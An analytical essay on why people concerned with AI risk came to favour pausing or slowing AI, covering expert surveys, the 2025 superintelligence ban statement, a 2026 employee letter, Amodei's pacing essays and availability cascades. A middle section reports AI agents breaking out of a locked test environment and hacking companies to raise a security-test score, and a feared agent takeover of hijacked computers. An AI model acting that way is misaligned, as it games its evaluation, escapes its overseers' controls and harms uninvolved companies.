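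Such an agreement can also hide the disagreement until someone has to decide which test to use and what counts as adequate protection. People who disagree about alignment will disagree about both. One critic argued that a company which stops "until" it believes its systems are safe still has competitors, which gives it a reason to avoid stopping and then to restart too early. The critic also objected to the assumption that protection would eventually be possible. Karnofsky did not think company policies were enough and expected that stricter government rules would be needed.

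The approach also depends on testers noticing danger in time, which Yudkowsky thought they might not do. Belrose had more reason to trust tests, because she thought training would usually remove hidden plans. Views on alignment therefore affect both whether and how people want to stop AI.

### What surveys can show

Experts strongly supported pausing AI development under certain conditions in a survey reported in *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous abilities. Of 51 respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that AGI laboratories should run such tests. In the same survey, 93% agreed that laboratories "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected".

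This result is too one-sided to show whether pessimists are keener on slowing AI. About 47 respondents agreed and only about four did not, so nearly everyone agreed, whatever they thought about alignment. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "sufficiently dangerous". Someone who thinks no AI will be that dangerous for fifty years could agree with the statement and still oppose any pause before then.

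In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. The overall totals do not show whether views on alignment explain this division. That would require comparing each researcher's preferred speed with their view of alignment.

Public opinion is even harder to connect with pessimism about alignment, because most people have never considered how hard alignment is. One reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another thought the public might accept a limit on larger AI systems, but doubted that it would accept a halt in chip development long enough to matter, which could cost many jobs and hurt the stock market. People who want AI to slow down may be thinking of their jobs or of films they have seen, and they may change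 their minds when they learn what a pause would involve.

### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) listed mass unemployment, the loss of freedom and dignity, and the erosion of human control among the signatories' fears. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people eventually signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

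This is a halt in the strict sense, and the first condition is about alignment. But the statement contains no forecast of when researchers will meet it. People who expect researchers to solve alignment in five years, and so expect a short ban, can sign alongside people who think researchers never will and hope for a permanent one. Both groups only have to agree that developers should show superintelligence is safe before they build it.

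The second condition could keep the ban in place even if researchers solved alignment. An aligned superintelligence might still do everyone's job, and voters might reject it for that reason. People can therefore support the ban without being pessimistic about alignment. This probably made the coalition broader, but it also means that we can't infer signatories' views on alignment from the fact that they signed.

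### A brake for automated research

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were not asking for a stop or a pause, and they disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

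In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reproduced and endorsed an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The employees wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They added that companies and countries might need time to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight, but competition discouraged any of them from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz said the letter had noticeably increased his hope of survival.

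The employees were therefore mainly worried about speed. They did not claim that alignment would probably fail, or that it had turned out to be harder than expected. But speed and technical pessimism are not fully separate, because alignment may not be solved in time either if the problem is hard or if dangerous AI arrives soon. In the middle row of the delay model, for example, moving dangerous AI from ten years away to one year away, with alignment equally hard, lowers the chance that alignment is solved first from 63% to about 10%. A two-year delay then raises that chance by 16 percentage points instead of 6.7. A person who comes to expect faster progress can therefore become a technical pessimist, and a stronger supporter of delay, without learning anything new about alignment.

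One week before the employees' appeal, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies while trying to get a higher score on a security test. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested that developers might have to control the pace of AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. Better computer security might be enough for this hardening, even if nobody learned to align the AI.

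State legislators put more weight on unsolved alignment. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the recent behaviour of AI systems a "warning shot". They objected to companies rushing to build highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety", and thought coordinated efforts to slow the most advanced development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But this objection would not apply if companies solved those problems first, and the lawmakers did not say that doing so was impossible.

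### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the employees' appeal. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him to slow the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

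The second reason is partly about alignment, since the agents had done things nobody asked them to do. But Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so he was not pessimistic about whether researchers could fix the problem. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to do with the time: run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside AI systems, and test them more thoroughly.

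He used the same reasoning to explain why a pause had made little sense to him in 2023. AI systems then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026, he thought, AI systems had become an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well.

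Amodei and Belrose both thought that alignment research needs powerful systems to study. From this premise, Belrose concluded in 2023 that governments should not freeze AI at the level of GPT-4, and Amodei concluded three years later that AI had become powerful enough for a slowdown to be useful. The argument supports delay only for people who expect researchers to use the time well. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would expect little from a delay of one or two years.

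Amodei's proposals were correspondingly modest. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to cooperate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that also applied to his competitors, though this does not make his argument wrong.

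In November he set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits were great, and he believed that companies could build it safely, with very small risks, if they made the right choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

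Amodei wanted to slow down because he thought alignment was solvable with more time, and said he would stop if he decided it was not. His case for slowing down rather than stopping therefore depends on whether that optimism is justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained on 2 December that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

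## Was the change driven by argument, events or community mood?

Amodei and the lawmakers of 2026 cited recent events as reasons to slow AI. Among people who had worried about AI for years, the change began earlier and its causes are harder to identify. Some may have reasoned that if alignment was going to fail, they needed another plan. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public reaction to them may have convinced others that slowing AI was feasible. The belief may also have spread through an availability cascade, in which people take up a view largely because they keep hearing it.

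These explanations can overlap, since a striking event can send people back to an argument they once ignored. But they predict different things:

| | Argument | Events | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people change | Soon after they meet the argument, whatever is in the news | After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and above all in spring 2023 | Slowly at first, then quickly as public statements pile up |
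| Reasons they give | Alignment will fail, so they need another plan | Voters and officials now take the danger seriously | People they trust believe it |
| Who changes first | The people most pessimistic about alignment | People who had thought politics was hopeless | People with little evidence of their own, or a lot to lose by disagreeing |

### How a cascade works

Cascades rely on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that people join in for both informational and reputational reasons. People learn from what others seem to believe, and they adjust what they say in public to keep others' acceptance.

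The informational part can mislead people even if everyone is sensible and honest. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. People speak in turn, and anyone left evenly split goes by their own evidence. If the first two people endorse the claim, a listener should put its probability at 84%. If the third person's own evidence points the other way, the probability is still 70%, so the third person endorses it too, as does everyone afterwards. A hundred endorsements then carry no more information than the first two. If the claim is false, there is a 9% chance that the first two people both get it wrong and everyone after them endorses it.

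Reputational pressure makes a claim look more widely accepted than it is, because people who doubt it keep quiet. It can also stop people from voicing a belief they hold. If some pessimists privately favoured slowing AI in 2021 but expected their friends to disapprove, a few bold posts could have prompted them to speak up. The change would then have looked sudden even though few people had changed their minds.

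Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". The Future of Life Institute, which gathered famous signatures for its pause letter, and MIRI, which wanted to shatter the Overton window, both partly fit this description. They were open about their aims, but an honest campaign can start a cascade as easily as a cynical one. Some signatories disagreed with much of the pause letter, so anyone who judged expert opinion by the number of names would have overestimated how many experts agreed. There is little sign, though, that these signatories signed to please their peers.

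### The change began before ChatGPT

Some people had proposed slowing AI before 2022. One reader of Grace's essay had argued in 2020 that nobody should build such dangerous technology until someone had proved it safe, but had found little support on LessWrong or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Another reader recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help if people found it embarrassing to work on AI capabilities, or perhaps on gain-of-function research. By that reader's account, Yudkowsky replied that human psychology doesn't work that way.

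Grace published her essay in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She wrote that she had been discussing the subject for many months and that people had moved towards her view during that time. In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, held in the winter of 2023–24, one reviewer remembered reading a draft of the essay about a year and a half earlier, so the draft probably dates from around the middle of 2022.

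ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the change, but earlier events may have helped. Google announced a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) the day before lc's post of April 2022, and OpenAI unveiled its image generator DALL·E 2 within days. That same week, a LessWrong user posted a call for the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm that AGI might be close, but later retracted it. The events explanation fits the dates much better if it counts AI progress as well as public reaction.

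The votes on lc's post look like more early evidence. The post told pessimists to try to delay AGI, and in a later copy of the forum's archive it has 678 points, the highest score of the month. "Death With Dignity" has 344. These scores are hard to interpret for several reasons:

- A score is not a headcount. LessWrong subtracts votes against a post from votes for it, and gives established users' votes more weight. "Death With Dignity" drew 545 comments against 138 for lc's post, so more people may have cared about it while disagreeing over it.
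- Users can vote on old posts. lc's post had nearly 650 points by the time somebody noticed that it still lacked a review, but this doesn't show how many it had before ChatGPT.
- Both posts appeared while LessWrong was running an experiment called Good Heart Week, for which it had replaced its usual points with tokens worth a dollar each. This may have changed how people voted.

Readers also vote for writing they enjoy. Harth's post asked the same pessimists to consider other plans and got only 93 points. lc's comparison with Israel and Iran was more vivid, and lc had tried talking to researchers. If the votes had measured only how far readers accepted the argument, the two scores would probably have been closer.

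### What people said had changed their minds

The reader of lc's post who had long opposed calls for a ban explained unusually clearly how they changed sides. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agree about the danger. The reader had thought the situation in AI was as if the only recognised climate experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives, so campaigners could not risk antagonising them.

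One reason for the change was that the reader's median date for AGI had moved from 2040 to about 2030, which left eight years to persuade the industry instead of eighteen. The other was that the reader had revised an earlier expectation that demonstrations and accidents would alarm people and make restrictions easier to win as AGI approached.

Both reasons concern whether there was time to wait, not whether alignment had become harder. Argument still drove this change, but the argument depended on a forecast of when AGI would arrive rather than on technical pessimism. This case is also evidence against the idea that growing public alarm made people favour slowing AI, since this reader had become less willing to wait for such alarm. Within a year, the public reacted more strongly than MIRI had expected, so the reader's original expectation may have been more accurate than it seemed in April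 2022.

"Death With Dignity" led another forum user to lose faith in MIRI. The user no longer believed that MIRI was working on a plan to solve the problem, and felt a need to take responsibility for it personally. This differs from a cascade, in which people come to rely more on what others think, because the user stopped relying on MIRI. The user did not say whether this led to support for slowing AI.

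Events explain MIRI's own turn better, since MIRI gave the public response as one of its main reasons. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument explanation. Yudkowsky was among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he asked for a halt later than several more hopeful people did. Grace had made her case for slowing AI months earlier, though she was only about as worried as the median researcher in her survey.

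Stated reasons are limited evidence, since few people write that they changed their minds because their friends had, and some may not realise that they did. Grace said only that people had moved towards her view while she was arguing for it. People can also feel social pressure when talking to a respected friend, so even a convert who remembers the argument accurately may have needed both the argument and the pressure.

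### Was the subject taboo?

lc had learned informally that the idea of persuading AI researchers to stop was "quasi-taboo" among people trying to prevent a catastrophe. The original wording seems to have been stronger, because a reader quoted the same sentence with just "taboo" in it.

One reader flatly denied that slowing AI was a taboo subject, having discussed it with various people off and on for five years. People can disagree with an idea, or not take it seriously enough, without forbidding it. Another reader thought the idea was obvious and felt free to discuss it, but was more hesitant to act on it because a clumsy attempt might make cooperation harder for everyone. A third felt inhibited even when thinking about the subject, and compared the feeling to being asked by a shop assistant, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, why they were buying so many cans of food. lc then withdrew the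 word "taboo", but still reported a lot of "weird resistance".

The resistance could have come from a norm of politeness. One reader thought that people in effective altruism were afraid of alienating powerful groups, and cited the most popular comment under lc's post, which warned against treating AI researchers as enemies. The resistance could also have been strategic, because some governance researchers hoped to become the experts whom officials would consult in a crisis. Another reader guessed that noisy campaigning would damage officials' trust in them. Under Grace's essay, a commenter claimed that some people could lose a job or a promotion merely for associating with advocates of suppressing AI research. Another commenter found this claim too vague to take seriously.

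Someone else noticed that most readers seemed to agree with lc, and wondered whether the earlier consensus had been real or only signalling. If it was only signalling, a few bold posts could have revealed hidden support. But readers might also have welcomed the question without wanting to act on the answer.

The dispute resumed that December. Critch, who had left MIRI around 2017, wrote that on LessWrong it felt fraught even to suggest that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth coordinating with. When he had once made a similar suggestion, a critic had asked why governments that would not ban gain-of-function research would jointly stop AI, and that reply had received 139 points. Critics told Critch that his accusation was unfair, because the whole field of AI governance starts from the idea that outsiders can help. They also thought readers had upvoted the reply because the question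 was good. One asked which part of the community he meant, since AI safety researchers in Berkeley generally respected governance work. Different circles probably had different norms.

A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the 2021 group chat, made a related complaint about a "taboo on criticizing MIRI" and Yudkowsky too harshly, which the commenter could break only when sufficiently annoyed. If many others felt the same way, MIRI's pessimism might have spread partly because few wanted to dispute it. However, the commenter later apologised and said the comment was wrong on many points.

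The comments suggest that some people raised the subject less often because they expected to lose a little goodwill by doing so. They are weaker evidence of a real taboo, which would be hard to reconcile with hundreds of votes and long public arguments.

### What LessWrong's reviewers remembered

LessWrong asks its users to judge, about a year later, which of each year's posts have lasted. One reviewer of lc's post called the idea blindingly obvious but said it had been outside the Overton window for too long. The reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky's TIME article had also made it acceptable to discuss, but credited lc with doing so first.

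Several reviewers thought Grace's essay had been influential. One wrote that it went against the prevailing narrative and helped change it. Another of these reviews adds little evidence, since its writer called it "trivial" and said it was there so that people could vote on the essay. The reviewer who had read the early draft remembered a large shift in strategy, their own included, at around the time the essay came out. But ChatGPT came out at almost the same time, so the timing can't show which of them caused the shift.

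This reviewer still ranked the essay among the most important of 2022 but worried about what had followed. In the reviewer's experience, people now argued for slowing AI in a much more rhetorical way, and the arguments that gained support were about lost jobs, broken copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. Anyone who accepted those arguments would have to oppose a large share of new technology, though the reviewer saw technological progress as the main source of humanity's success. The reviewer felt drawn to ally with people who cared about these problems and little about extinction. Such an alliance might be a good idea, but it is hard to join one without your beliefs drifting towards those of your allies. With the subject now in public debate, the reviewer feared it was too late for a sane conversation about this drawback.

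This is first-hand evidence of reputational pressure, though it dates from after the change. A campaigner who privately thinks copyright is unrelated to extinction has a reason not to say so. This pressure can make the public case for slowing AI look more unified than it is.

A later commenter similarly distinguished what people believe from what they say, arguing that MIRI changed after 2022 mainly by becoming much more willing to criticise AI companies and effective altruists openly. Another complained that MIRI had changed course without publicly examining why the friendlier approach had once seemed sensible. If MIRI did examine this privately, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was in its beliefs and how much was only in its tone.

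### What studies of the community can show

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies, and several co-authors studied how the AI safety field develops its ideas. They traced how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had drawn several communities together. They described four ways these ideas grow and spread: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

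Any of these could carry a cascade. A newcomer might take career advice, read a forecast and enter a competition without noticing that all three rest on the judgement of the same few people. But good arguments spread by the same routes, and most academic fields have similar ones, so the routes alone don't explain why a particular person changed their mind about slowing AI. The article also mostly leaves out parallel communities, so it cannot show that this one is more prone to cascades than others.

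The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* attributes a stronger claim to Ahmed, that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community and that much of it has roots in American hostility to China. The spiral would be close to a cascade. The claim about China fits this case less well, because fear that China will build AGI first is usually a reason to hurry. That fear would better explain why people resisted slowing AI than why they came to support it.

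In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed treats familiar stories about AI, including the claim that it threatens human existence, as political artifacts that influence what governments fund and journalists write. That may well be right, but a story can have political effects and still be true.

Social pressure may also shape people's confidence that AI is safe, perhaps as much as it shapes fear of AI. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quoted Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's introduction to the journal issue on AI and power that examined the culture of AI safety. They argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

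Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Independent criticism is the most important of those strengths here, because people who all read the same forum are less likely to notice when many endorsements are based on the same evidence. But lc could also publish an unpopular idea on that forum without first persuading a referee.

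### Why a cascade can spread a true belief

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. They trust doctors, and other people's disapproval of smoking probably reinforced the belief, but it is still true. In the example of people speaking in turn, a claim that a hundred people endorse based on two people's evidence still has an 84% chance of being true. Listeners go wrong if they treat the hundred endorsements as independent evidence and become almost certain.

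Kuran and Sunstein (2012), in *Controlling Availability Cascades*, described the effects of these social mechanisms as "possibly desirable, but sometimes harmful". One harm they had in mind was mass anxiety about foods that scientists had not found to be dangerous. Scientists can test a food, but nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so it is harder to tell whether alarm about AI is justified. Tracing how the alarm spread does not answer that question.

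In their original article, Kuran and Sunstein proposed giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules, and giving the public an easily accessible scientific database. Surveys of experts serve part of the database's purpose because they can correct false impressions of what experts think, though the experts may still be wrong. When lc claimed a consensus among alignment researchers that AGI built at that time would almost certainly be bad, a reader replied with a survey that showed no such consensus.

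### Records that would separate the explanations

The early dates and the reader's forecast of 2030 suggest that argument and faster AI progress moved some of the first converts. There is much less evidence about the larger number who followed in 2023, and several kinds of record would help:

- Dated emails, meeting notes and comments on drafts would show whether people favoured slowing AI before they said so in public. Some of these probably exist, since Shah and others commented on a draft of Grace's essay.
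- A yearly survey of the same people could have asked for their chance that alignment succeeds in time, their median date for AGI, their chance that governments act, and the policy they preferred. If their preferred policy moved with the first answer, technical pessimism was probably important. If it moved with the third, the public and political response was.
- The same survey, given once anonymously and once under people's own names, would have measured reputational pressure. A gap in 2021 would suggest hidden support for slowing AI, and a gap in the other direction in 2023 would suggest hidden doubt.
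- The date of each vote on lc's post would show how much of its support came before ChatGPT.

It would also help to know when AI researchers who never read LessWrong changed their minds. If they did so at the same time as its users, shared events are the likelier cause. If the forum's users changed their minds months earlier, something inside the community probably mattered more, though this could be either its arguments or its social pressures. Nobody can now go back and survey people in 2021 and 2023, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so the private documents are the best evidence that someone could still collect.
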